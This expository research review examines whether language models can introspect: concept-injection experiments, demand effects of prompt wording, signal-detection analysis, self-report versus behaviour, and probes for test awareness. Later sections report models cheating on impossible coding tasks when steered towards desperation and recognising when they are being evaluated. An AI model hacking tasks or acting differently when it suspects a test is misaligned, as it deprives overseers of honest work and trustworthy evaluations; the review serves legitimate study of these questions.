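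The guess probably comes partly from the form of the question, which requires a model that says "yes" to name a topic. When simply asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of about 97%. But the question about injected thoughts did not make "apple" likely without steering, and Llama rarely says "apple" when asked for a word, so the habit of guessing it remains partly unexplained.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something has happened but not what it was. On their account, a model names the right concept because steering eventually pushes the word into its reply. Consistent with this, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones took 15 to about 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the question, detection claims hardly changed, but at the middle and later layers the model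 mentioned the right concept much less often.

This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what an intervention did. If the prompt describes the expected effect, a model steered towards calm might notice a disturbance, infer from the description that it ought to be calm, and report that it is. Its "yes" would reflect the steering, but the content of its report would come from the prompt. Concept injection makes such errors visible because the prompt does not tell the model which concept to expect.

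A model steered towards bread might claim to detect an injected concept because answering "yes" to Lindsey's question lets it mention bread. To remove that incentive, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, compared with about 20% under the original prompt. Macar and colleagues also offered rewards for detection but threatened a penalty for naming any concept, and the models still detected injections without false positives.

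### Distortion, disruption or detection

The disagreement about these results is mainly over how steering affects a model's answer. One possibility is that it biases the model towards saying "yes", as Hahami and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Macar and colleagues cite a similar result by Godet in the larger Mistral-22B, which steering pushed towards agreeing that 1 + 1 = 3. This bias can account for the apparent detection in these models. But Godet also found above-chance detection in a task that did not ask for a "yes" or "no", so the bias may not be the full explanation.

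*Introspection or entropy?* makes the same comparison between introspective and factual questions and concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. If steering merely disrupted the model's processing, its answers would become less certain. On a question that the model normally answers with a confident "no", this would make "yes" more likely even if the steering did not favour "yes" in particular.

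A yes-bias should not change a model's answers to questions it normally answers "yes", while disruption should turn some of them into "no". Lederman and Mahowald's 20 questions happened to include a few of this kind. Unsteered, both models wrongly said that a household fire can destroy a diamond. Under steering, Qwen said so in only 51.5% of trials and Llama in 30.1%. This looks more like disruption than a push towards "yes", but the researchers asked each question only once without steering, so the models may not have answered "yes" reliably even without it.

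Disruption does not easily explain the results on the remaining questions, where the steered models kept answering "no". On those questions, steering lowered the probability of "yes" relative to "no" at most layers. On the question about injected thoughts, steering often raised this ratio by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, even on trials where the model went on to deny any injection. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, likewise found that signs of detection inside a Qwen model faded in the last layers. Disruption could still explain these results if it mainly affects questions on which the model has little information, and the question about injected thoughts is plausibly one of them.

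Singh and colleagues accept that models detect something and ask what it is. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept without anyone editing its activations. A model that can recognise tampering with its activations should be able to tell these trials from real injections. Four open models often classified the gaslight trials as injections, even after the researchers told them to distinguish the two. The researchers conclude that the models were responding to anything unusual.

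This shows that text alone can produce false reports of an injection. The stray "Bread." in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment produced no false positives, perhaps because one unexplained word influences the model less than a prompt designed to change its state. The reports in the gaslight trials are also only partly wrong, since the prompt may have put the model into an unusual state. In a study of a calming procedure, a vivid description of the procedure might produce the same sense of disturbance as the procedure itself.

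Singh and colleagues add that even a model that passed their test might not be monitoring its own states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large would detect many injections accurately. A researcher who only wants to know whether steering took place could use this rule, but it would not show how the model had changed.

### A default "no" inside Gemma

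Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They decomposed parts of the network into features, components that respond to recognisable patterns in text or processing. Some features, which the researchers call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when nobody has steered the model. An injection activates many other features in the layers just after it, which together suppress the gates and allow the model to say "yes".

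To test this, they steered the model but returned the most important gate features to their unsteered levels, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave an unsteered model the gate activity of a steered one, it claimed detection in up to 25.1% of trials. The features that most strongly promoted "Yes" made no meaningful difference in either test.

This is good evidence against the simplest kind of yes-bias, in which the vector happens to point towards "yes". The researchers found more good evidence against it by steering along the difference between two concepts, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. If one direction pushed the model towards "yes", the other should push it away, but in 23.3% of pairs drawn from easily detected concepts, both directions led the model to claim detection. This result does not rule out disruption, which a large enough push in any direction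 could cause.

The mechanism may also help explain Qwen's false claims about the hands and the cow. Many gate features respond to text that comes before or within negative answers to questions in general. If an injection weakens a general tendency to say "no", the model may become more likely to accept whatever the researcher has just suggested. This is a conjecture, because Macar and colleagues studied Gemma, not Qwen. Steering Gemma during the question about hands and recording the same gates would test it.

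Gemma seems to acquire its default "no" after pre-training, and in the open model OLMo 3.1 32B this happened during preference training. After instruction tuning, OLMo claimed detection more often on untreated trials than on treated ones. Preference training, which people often blame for excessive agreement, reduced its false positives to around zero, and the model began to distinguish the two kinds of trial. Preference data on any single subject produced at least a small improvement.

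Even with this mechanism, the models' reports depend partly on how the prompt is framed. Macar and colleagues tried seven versions of the prompt on Gemma and Qwen3-235B. The models still detected injections, and still gave no false positives, when a sceptical version put the injection rate at only 20% and asked them to be conservative. But when the prompt told them what an injection should feel like, describing it as a strong association or something "on the tip of your tongue", false positives rose and correct detections fell.

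### Trained reluctance to report

Low false-positive rates are less reassuring if models have learned to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues suspected that training Gemma to refuse harmful requests had also taught it to make such denials, so they removed the direction associated with refusal from its activations. Correct detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. The share of trials on which Gemma both detected an injection and correctly named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

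The change may have made Gemma more willing to report without making it better at detecting. In a standard model of detection, a reporter with the same ability but a much stricter threshold for saying "yes" would give 10.8% correct detections and about 0.1% false positives, which the researchers could easily have measured as zero. The original "no" answers would then reflect Gemma's caution, and wouldn't show that the question didn't influence its answers.

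Lindsey's results support the same conclusion. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better. But some of those versions also had high false-positive rates. Trained denial counteracts the cues in the prompt, so removing it may reveal both real detection and susceptibility to suggestion.

Such denials also depend partly on the chat template, the standard set of markers developers use to separate the turns of a conversation. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, found that eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters were more likely to write disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" when the template was present, and more likely to write "I feel" when it was absent. In three of the models, adding or removing a single direction in the activations had a similar effect. A researcher could therefore get different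 self-reports from the same model by changing only the formatting.

In Gemma, removing the template lowered the detection rate and left false positives at zero, so removing it does not always increase detections. Disclaimers about being an AI and denials of an injected thought may have separate causes, or the larger model may behave differently.

### Training models to detect steering

If models can detect more than they report, training might get them to report more of it. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that they added to Gemma's activations on every trial. The training examples paired injections of 400 concepts with a "yes" that named the concept, and trials with no injected concept with a "no". On 100 concepts not in the training set, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points without any false positives, and detection with correct naming rose by 54.7 points. The researchers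 think the vector mostly made the model more assertive in reporting what it already registered.

They also cite fine-tuning experiments by Rivera and Africa, in which models detected steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and named 71.2% of unfamiliar concepts, again with no false positives. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model to detect injected concepts with 100% accuracy and name them with 84% accuracy.

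These figures are far better than those of untrained models, and demand is a poor explanation for them because the question is the same on every trial, so its wording can't indicate when to answer "yes". The trained ability may still be narrow. Thompson and colleagues found that training their model to detect injections did little to help it name the injected concepts, and that neither kind of training helped it much to control which concepts were active in its own processing. A model that detects injections accurately could correctly report that it had been steered and still be unable to tell whether the steering had made it calmer. Its accuracy on one familiar question also doesn't show that it would be accurate on a new one, such as whether it can feel its hands.

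### Which controls address demand

The controls in these experiments rule out different explanations, depending on whether the researcher keeps the injection, the suggestive wording or both.

| Control | Injection present? | Suggestion present? | What frequent "yes" answers would indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question on untreated trials | No | Yes | The wording alone produces the report |
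| Ordinary factual questions | Yes | No | Steering causes a general yes-bias |
| Questions about hands or the cow | Yes | Yes | Steering makes the model accept suggestions |
| Question about another model | Yes | Yes | The report does not depend on whose state is in question |
| Prompt that pushes the model towards a concept | No | Yes | The model reports anything unusual as an injection |

Ordinary factual questions are the usual check for bias, but they don't test for demand effects because they contain no hint of what the researcher hopes to find. The untreated trials test the effect of the hint without steering. Only the false claims with a matching introduction and the question about another model test the hint while steering is active, and these are the controls on which Qwen did badly. Neither control reverses what the researcher appears to want. In nearly all the prompts he is interested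 in detection, and the sceptical version only adds a request for more caution.

For Eleos AI Research, Shiller (2026) reran earlier experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection*. He also tested several explanations that don't involve introspection and examined how much models' denials of mental states stem from their identity as AIs. He calls the results "fairly messy". He thinks other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it, but that definitive conclusions aren't yet possible.

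Shiller's verdict depends partly on his assumption that nobody should take for granted that current training is likely to produce introspection. On that assumption, an alternative that explains most of the evidence is enough to cast doubt on the rest. Someone who starts out finding introspection more plausible could read Macar and colleagues' work on Gemma as support for it. The most promising candidates are commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot alter, and Shiller argues that researchers with access must now show that these models differ from open ones. For Claude, a useful start would be to repeat the questions about the hands and the cow, since Lindsey's published check with unrelated questions covers only the general bias.

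## Changing the description while the intervention stays the same

Researchers can directly test how much a model's answer depends on the description of an injection by repeating the same injection under different descriptions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this with 24 prompts. In one comparison, a few paragraphs of background text raised the probability of a "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, partly because the model became better at detecting the injection. But a different text of similar length raised the probability to 47% when there was no injection.

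### One injection and 24 prompts

The researchers mainly studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. As a model reads, it stores some intermediate results for each token in the KV cache and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers steered Qwen towards one of nine concepts, such as cats or truth, while it processed the first message and a fixed reply that contained only a pair of brackets. They then removed the steering and asked Qwen about the injection.

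The visible text was identical with and without the injection, and the model had written none of it, so it couldn't infer an injection from odd wording in its own replies. That inference might be possible in the standard procedure, where steering continues while the model answers. Here, any difference between the two conditions had to come from the stored results.

The researchers supplied the words "The answer is" and measured P("yes"), the probability that Qwen's next word would be "yes", instead of having it write a full answer. This reveals shifts of a tenth of a percentage point, which would take thousands of sampled answers to detect.

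They described the procedure in four ways, and the question changed to match.

| Description | What the prompt said the researcher did | What it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Injected a concept into the model's activations | Whether the model detected an injected thought |
| Wrong | Fine-tuned the model's weights to favour a concept | Whether the model detected the fine-tuning |
| Vague | Something undisclosed that makes a concept more salient | Whether any concept seemed particularly salient |
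| Poetic | Nothing specific, but a concept might be "echoing" | Whether anything was echoing |

The experiment combined each description with six kinds of background. One had no document, and another had a supportive document that said models can introspect, explained how information from earlier text reaches later computation, and reproduced the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The other four used documents of similar length: meaningless Latin filler, a poetic passage about attention, a cheerful text about gardening, and a history of introspection in human psychology.

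Under the correct description with no document, P("yes") was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. With the supportive document, the figures were 0.8% and 39.9%.

### Separating detection from willingness

A model may say "yes" more often after an injection because it detects injections better or because it has become readier to say "yes". Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that the evidence the model receives varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and that an injection shifts the whole curve towards stronger evidence. The model says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

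Let H be the rate of "yes" answers on injected trials and F the rate on untreated trials. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.025) is about −1.96. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. It is 0 when the model says "yes" equally often on injected and untreated trials. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a positive value means the model is biased toward answering "no".

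Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured probabilities and did not count answers, so the following calculation treats their mean probabilities as rates. With no document:

d′ = z(0.003) − z(0.002) ≈ −2.75 + 2.88 = 0.13

c ≈ (2.75 + 2.88) / 2 ≈ 2.8

With the supportive document:

d′ = z(0.399) − z(0.008) ≈ −0.26 + 2.41 = 2.15

c ≈ (0.26 + 2.41) / 2 ≈ 1.3

The document made Qwen both more sensitive to injections and more willing to report them. Greater willingness alone can't explain the result. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.13, a model that said "yes" on 39.9% of injected trials would also have said "yes" on about 35% of untreated trials, but Qwen did so on only 0.8%. Higher sensitivity doesn't explain all of it either, because with the old criterion for saying "yes", Qwen would have said it on only about 4% of injected trials.

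Some cues give a model a reason to be more or less willing to give a certain answer without helping it detect anything. For example, if a model learns that most of the texts it will judge came from an AI, it should answer "AI" more often, though it knows no more about any particular text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, stated such a base rate to models judging whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Models with only pre-training shifted their answers less than the stated rate warranted, and most post-trained models shifted theirs more.

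Rounding in the two probabilities alone means the value of 0.13 could be anything from 0 to about 0.27, but even 0.27 is far below 2.15. Another test suggests that the supportive document did more than make "yes" more likely. The researchers gave Qwen a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and measured how much information its choice of number gave about the injected concept. The supportive document raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, where perfect identification would give 3.17, and a general readiness to say "yes" can't help a model choose the right number.

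However, Qwen identified some injected concepts far more often than others. With the supportive document, it picked "programming" in 99.7% of the trials in which the researchers injected that concept, but also in 43% of all trials. It picked "cats" in only 0.4% of the trials in which they injected cats. The researchers took these readings from one of the last layers because the signal weakens before it reaches the output.

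### A longer text also means a longer injection

The supportive document changed the intervention as well as the description, because the researchers steered Qwen throughout the first message and the document made that message longer. Pearson-Vogel pointed this out in an earlier blog post, *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (published as vgel), and tested Latin filler with the same number of tokens as the document. The post also reports a version with a false statement about the injection's location. The table applies the formulas above to the post's results for "cat".

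| First message | P("yes") without injection | P("yes") with injection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.15% | 0.52% | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Latin filler | 0.02% | 4.2% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Supportive document | 0.76% | 53.1% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Supportive document, wrong location | 3.3% | 22.3% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Pearson-Vogel concluded that length alone did not explain the rise, since filler raised P("yes") to only 4.2%. That is correct, but on these figures filler produced about two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity. The supportive document's largest additional effect was to make the model less reluctant to answer "yes". These figures come from a single concept, and the filler figure depends on a probability of 2 in 10,000, so they need checking against the full data.

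Accuracy alone would hide this pattern. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues mostly report the average of the "yes" rate on injected trials and the "no" rate on untreated ones, on which guessing would score 50%. With the filler prompt, the model scores about 52%, because a model that almost always says "no" stays close to 50% even if its few "yes" answers are mostly on injected trials.

In the version with the wrong location, the prompt described the injection as affecting only the text between the brackets in the reply, when it actually covered both messages. The document and the steering were unchanged. The false sentence more than halved sensitivity but barely changed the criterion. A description can therefore affect how well a model reports an intervention, as well as how readily it does so.

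The criterion also includes any preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, and then asked reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", to which "no" meant using it. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for answering "no" accounted for most of the apparent reluctance to act. The other twelve remained reluctant after Dong and colleagues corrected for this preference. In the experiments on Qwen, "yes" always meant detection, so Qwen's high criterion could reflect a reluctance to claim introspection or a habit of answering "no".

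### "Yes" without an injection

The poetic document had the most striking effect on untreated trials. Under the correct description, it raised P("yes") on these trials from 0.2% with no document to 47%. This is a framing effect, since there was no intervention to detect. The document told the reader to trust whatever stands out and described attention as a process that picks out what matters, but it never mentioned injected thoughts. It may have suggested that the researcher hoped for a "yes", or it may only have made "yes" a more natural continuation.

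Injecting a concept under this prompt made "yes" less likely. Something similar happened in the larger Llama-3.3-70B with the supportive document. Llama's accuracy fell from 75.2% with no document to 37.9% with the supportive one, largely because its false-positive rate rose to 97%. These figures imply a "yes" rate of about 73% after an injection, which a researcher who ran only injected trials might have mistaken for good detection.

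Llama's sensitivity with the document works out at about −1.3. Greater willingness to answer "yes" can't make it negative because, as Laubrock explains, a bias towards one answer affects trials with and without an injection alike. Perhaps steering the model while it read the document weakened the document's influence, so the model was pushed less towards "yes" on injected trials. Starting the injection after the document would test this explanation.

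Qwen2.5-72B responded differently again. Under the correct description, its accuracy was 55% with no document and at least 79% with any of the five documents, including the gardening text and the filler. The supportive document had no special advantage over the others. A framing's effect in one model is therefore a poor predictor of its effect in another, even when both come from the same developer.

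### Wrong and vague descriptions

In Qwen-32B, wrongly telling the model that researchers had fine-tuned its weights gave broadly similar results to describing the intervention correctly. Without the supportive document, accuracy never exceeded 57% under the correct description or 61% under the wrong one. With the document, accuracy was higher under the wrong description, at 84% compared with 70%.

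The researchers counted "yes" as correct whenever they had injected a concept. But under the wrong description, the question was about fine-tuning, which had not happened. The model's answers depended on a real intervention, but the prompt determined which intervention "yes" referred to.

A model can also draw the content of its report from text in its context. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok." with the injected word in Qwen3-235B's earlier reply, the rate of correctly naming the concept rose from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer. Claims of detection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. The model seems to have inferred the injected concept from the visible word.

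Under the vague description, Qwen-32B's accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with the filler. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that mentioning manipulation of the model's internals may trigger a trained denial, which a question about salience avoids. Alternatively, a model may be able to represent what seems prominent more easily than what someone did to its activations. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that the injected concept could make the model answer "yes" to this question. If an injection makes cats salient, "yes" is correct even if the model did not detect the intervention.

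Each of the four descriptions came with a different question, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of framing. Comparing documents under the same description and question is cleaner, although the documents differ in length.

Other changes in presentation affect reports. Macar and colleagues kept the injection identical but presented the exchange to Gemma 3 27B as a conversation between characters called Alice and Bob, or as a scene for the model to write. Both versions produced false reports, while the standard format had produced none. Requiring the answer in the format "Detection: Yes/No" suppressed detection in Gemma but not in the larger Qwen3-235B.

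Rewording the description does not always change the reports. Ferrara tried three wordings and four strengths of steering towards emotions such as pain and fear. In 99.7% of trials, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same category of report with the steering re-applied as it gave from the text alone. In one exception, which combined a wording modelled on concept injection with the strongest steering, Llama reported a change only when the steering was on in 8 of 120 trials. Such stability does not make the reports informative, as with Szeider's example of a model that always answers "4".

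### Predicting an answer under a named intervention

A model can also predict what it would report under an intervention that isn't being applied. In the workshop paper *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), Konrad tested whether these predictions follow the intervention named in the prompt or the examples that come with it.

Konrad built steering vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm in three open models. When the target is joy, for example, the steered model first answers questions such as "How do you feel right now?", once under joy and once under a different emotion, such as anger. Konrad then removes the steering and asks the model to predict the answer it would give under joy. The prompt may include example answers that the model gave under anger, even though the named intervention is still joy.

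The main measure, source pull, compares the prediction with both steered answers:

source pull = S(R, Y_source) − S(R, Y_target)

R is the model's prediction, Y_source is its answer under the wrong emotion, and Y_target is its answer under the named one. S measures how much two texts' content words overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for a complete match. Positive source pull means the prediction is closer to the wrong emotion's answer than to the named emotion's. Konrad averaged source pull over 240 combinations of question and emotions.

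| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four unlabelled examples from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Change | +0.055 | +0.066 | +0.126 |
| Actual answer under the named steering | −0.957 | −0.751 | −0.900 |

The examples moved all three models towards the wrong emotion, and the 95% intervals with and without examples did not overlap. Eight examples had a larger effect than four, bringing source pull to about +0.11 in Qwen and Gemma and +0.18 in Llama. Redacting the answers but keeping the example questions brought source pull to zero or near zero in Gemma and below zero in the other two, so the pull came mainly from the text of the answers.

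These shifts are small. The last row shows the source pull a perfect prediction would have, calculated by replacing the prediction with the model's real answer under the named steering. The wrong examples moved the predictions by about 6% of that amount in Qwen, 9% in Gemma and 14% in Llama.

The models also predicted poorly without any examples. A model that could accurately predict its steered answers would score near the bottom row, but all three scored close to zero. Konrad's results are therefore better evidence that misleading text influences a guess than that it overrides accurate self-knowledge. The models had little reason to distrust the examples, because the prompt introduced them as earlier answers by the same speaker and left out that they came from another emotion.

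When Konrad labelled the examples, the labels affected source pull in Gemma and Llama. Source pull was −0.017 in Gemma and +0.004 in Llama when the prompt correctly attributed the examples to the wrong emotion, and +0.026 and +0.033 when it falsely attributed them to the target. Qwen's source pull stayed close to zero under both labels.

Konrad also made the models state which emotion the examples came from before predicting. None of the models showed a clear pull towards the wrong emotion when the attribution was correct. When it was false, source pull was +0.094 in Gemma and +0.041 in Llama, again with no clear effect in Qwen. However, the prompt with the correct attribution also told the model to ignore the content of the examples, while the prompt with the false one told it to use them, so the difference between these conditions partly measures how well the models follow instructions.

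### What a single prompt cannot show

Konrad gives a formal reason for varying both the prompt and the intervention. One model might consult its internal state before answering, while another uses only the prompt and the name of the intervention. As long as the intervention stays the same, the second model can match the first model's distribution of answers exactly under every prompt. Reports collected under one intervention therefore can't show which model produced them, however accurate they are. Experimenters can test whether reports depend on the internal state by changing it while keeping the words fixed. Changing only the words shows how much the reports depend on the description.

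Konrad proposes that a model should fail the test if the 95% interval for source pull lies entirely above zero, and pass if the interval includes zero. This rule makes the test easier to pass in a smaller experiment, because the interval is wider. A better rule would set the largest acceptable shift beforehand and require the whole interval to fall below it.

Stability under different prompts is also the wrong goal in some cases. With the supportive document, Qwen-32B said "yes" much more often after an injection and still rarely without one, so most of the very large change in its answers was an improvement. A test that penalised every change would count this against the model. When researchers can switch an intervention on and off, it is better to check whether the new wording changes the gap between treated and untreated trials or raises the rate of "yes" in both.

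### Explaining and leading

The supportive document explains how a model could detect an injection and also suggests that it will. Similarly, a doctor who says "press here and you'll feel a lump" tells the patient both where to feel and what to find. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have given two fair descriptions of the document. In an earlier abstract, they described it as "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms", and in the current one they call it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

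The results don't support separating the two by whether the text is true. A false statement about the injection's location reduced sensitivity, while the false story about fine-tuning did no harm and scored higher when combined with the supportive document. In a LessWrong post on an earlier version of the study, the researchers noted that helpful information "need not necessarily be straightforwardly true". They also described some prompts as putting the model "in the mood" to report introspection, even if that meant more false positives.

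The document might also have helped by weakening a trained denial. If that denial had turned most answers into "no" regardless of the evidence, weakening it should have raised "yes" answers by the same factor on trials with and without an injection. Instead, the ratio of "yes" answers on trials with an injection to those on trials without one rose from about 1.5 to about 50. The denial may be more selective, or the longer injection may have given the model more to detect.

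The same document improved detection in Qwen-32B and produced a 97% false-positive rate in Llama-70B, so reading it isn't enough to determine whether it explains the intervention or leads the model to report one. Trials without an intervention revealed this difference between the models. But even in Qwen, those trials can't show which part of the document helped, because the explanation and the encouragement always appeared together.

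None of the six backgrounds told the model that it could not detect an injection. The history of human introspection described doubts about people's self-reports but didn't mention AI. A counter-demand version of the supportive document could keep the explanation of how information flows and replace the encouraging passages with equally long ones saying that models fail at this task. If sensitivity stayed near 2.15, the encouragement would not have been necessary to reach that level. If it fell, the encouragement might have helped the model detect the injection, or the discouragement might have stopped the model from reporting injections it could still detect.

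## Checking reports against behaviour and internal measurements

Szeider left open whether the description of his sham relief tool changed the models' state or only their ratings. Answering that requires a second measure that doesn't share the ratings' weaknesses.

### What makes a second measure independent

An independent check on a model's report must not rely on the model's answer to the leading question, and the framing must not be able to influence it in the same way. Suppose a prompt promises that a tool relieves strain, and the model then rates its strain lower. A second questionnaire would add little, because the model could answer it from the same promise. Scoring how calm the model's replies sound would also add little, because a promise of relief suggests a calm tone as well as a low rating.

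A measure that never changed would also meet these conditions, so researchers need to check that a measure responds to the state in question. They can apply an intervention they have other reasons to think effective and see whether the measure changes.

A model's report of calm could be checked against how often it cheats on programming tasks. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along its internal representations of emotions. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, steering towards "desperate" made the model more likely to cheat on impossible programming tasks, while steering towards "calm" made it less likely. Anthropic suggests that strengthening representations of calm could make models write less hacky code. A promise of relief doesn't mention code, so if cheating fell after one,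 the fall would be harder to explain as the model doing what it thought the experimenter wanted. The strength of the "calm" representation could serve as an internal measure.

### Questionnaires and behaviour in separate conversations

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested when models' answers about themselves predict their behaviour. They gave 11 models four tasks measuring risk-taking in a card game, conformity to a group (their test of sycophancy), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. The models also answered questionnaires. One asked about the specific task, for example whether the model intended to flip cards carefully, and another measured the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits.

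Each model did each task about 54 times, with different sampling settings, system prompts and versions of the questionnaire. The researchers calculated the correlation between answers and behaviour across these runs, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. In each run, the model did the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a new one with the same settings but no record of its answers.

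| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one arrangement and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

These figures are for the task-specific questionnaire. The Big Five predicted almost nothing, even within one conversation.

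On the sycophancy task, the models' stated intentions were fairly similar in both arrangements (a correlation of +0.59), but their behaviour was not. The researchers conclude that the questionnaire shaped the models' behaviour when the questionnaire was still in the context. Its versions described opposite strategies, and models tended to adopt the strategy they had to evaluate, without being told to. Asking for a report can therefore produce agreement between the report and later behaviour in the same conversation. A model that writes "I feel calm" and then works patiently on the next task may only be acting in line with its answer.

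Most of the honesty correlation remained when the answers and the behaviour came from separate conversations, which suggests that something in the model shapes both. But when the researchers pooled the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. A stable correlation can also be misleading, because on the implicit bias task, runs with stronger stated intentions to avoid bias produced more stereotyped responses, whether the conversations were shared or separate.

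Low correlations might mean there was little to detect, since a different sampling setting may hardly change a model's dispositions. The researchers therefore also gave the models 30 personas. The personas generally made self-descriptions more stable from one conversation to the next, and more varied in half of the model-task combinations. Still, none of the nine models that had lost the correlation regained it.

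### The same steering for both measures

A questionnaire and a task use different prompts, which could themselves cause a mismatch between a model's answers and its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by adding the same steering vector, at the same layers and strength, while a model answered a questionnaire in one conversation and played a risk-taking game in another.

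The researchers tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models played two games, one in which they chose how many cards to turn over and one in which they chose how far to pump up a balloon. They also answered two questionnaires, one about risky activities and one about general personality. The researchers counted a vector's effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

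| What the researchers built the vector from | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk questionnaire), 6.9 (personality) |

Vectors built from descriptions of people, including the Big Five profiles, passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests on self-reports and in none of 40 on behaviour. Steering made the models describe themselves as bolder without reliably making them take more risks. Stronger steering did not eliminate this mismatch.

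The instruction vectors seemed to move both measures. But one of the instructions was to "flip as many cards as possible", and much of the vectors' effect on behaviour came from pushing the model towards larger quantities. After the researchers removed the directions associated with such surface cues, the instruction vectors retained only 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for vectors built from the model's own choices.

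Vectors that changed behaviour had little in common with those that changed self-reports. When the researchers removed whatever a vector shared with the vectors for the other measure, it kept 92–102% of its effect. They could also combine a vector of each kind, with one reversed, so that a model reported more risk-taking while taking fewer risks, or the other way round. This worked in 69–89% of attempts, depending on the model.

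These prompts didn't hint at a hoped-for result, so steering can change a model's report without changing its behaviour, and that mismatch is not enough to diagnose a demand effect. Behaviour can also change without the report changing. In a small experiment described in the blog post *The Introspection Gap*, Qwen3-8B wrote more angrily when steered towards anger but rated its anger at 0.0 when asked directly. The rating rose when the model was asked what a researcher would predict, though that question may only prompt a guess.

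Unchanged behaviour is also weak evidence that the state has not changed. Vectors built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so a change that shows up in one task can be absent from another. The study covers only one trait and single decisions, and reports and behaviour may be more closely linked in larger models.

### Probes for test awareness

Researchers can also measure activations without asking the model anything. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Several teams have built probes for test awareness, a model's recognition that someone may be testing it.

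In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair named a plausible website or organisation, and the other named an obviously invented one. Three models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and another model marked the passages that mentioned a possible test. Probes distinguished the activations in these passages from those in ordinary reasoning with 92.7–95.4% accuracy.

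To validate the probes, Abdelnabi and Salem edited the models' weights along the probe's direction. In QwQ-32B, the share of responses that reasoned about being evaluated rose from 17.7% to 57.9% with one edit and fell to 0.81% with the opposite one. The edits had similar effects on a separate set of harmful requests. But the passages used to train the probe already mentioned testing, so it may partly detect talk about tests. With QwQ's activations from just before it began to respond, accuracy was only about 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

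Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe by comparing models' activations on 16 pairs of prompts, without using anything the models had written. In each pair, one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In all six open models they tested, the probe at the best layer separated benchmark questions from ordinary messages with an AUROC above 0.7. So given a random benchmark question and a random ordinary message, it rated the benchmark question as more test-like more than 70% of the time.

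However, the probe hardly predicted when a model would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and a random direction did better in four of the six. Steering along the probe's direction still made models mention tests more often. Steering can therefore show that a direction can influence what a model writes without showing that it explains what the model normally writes.

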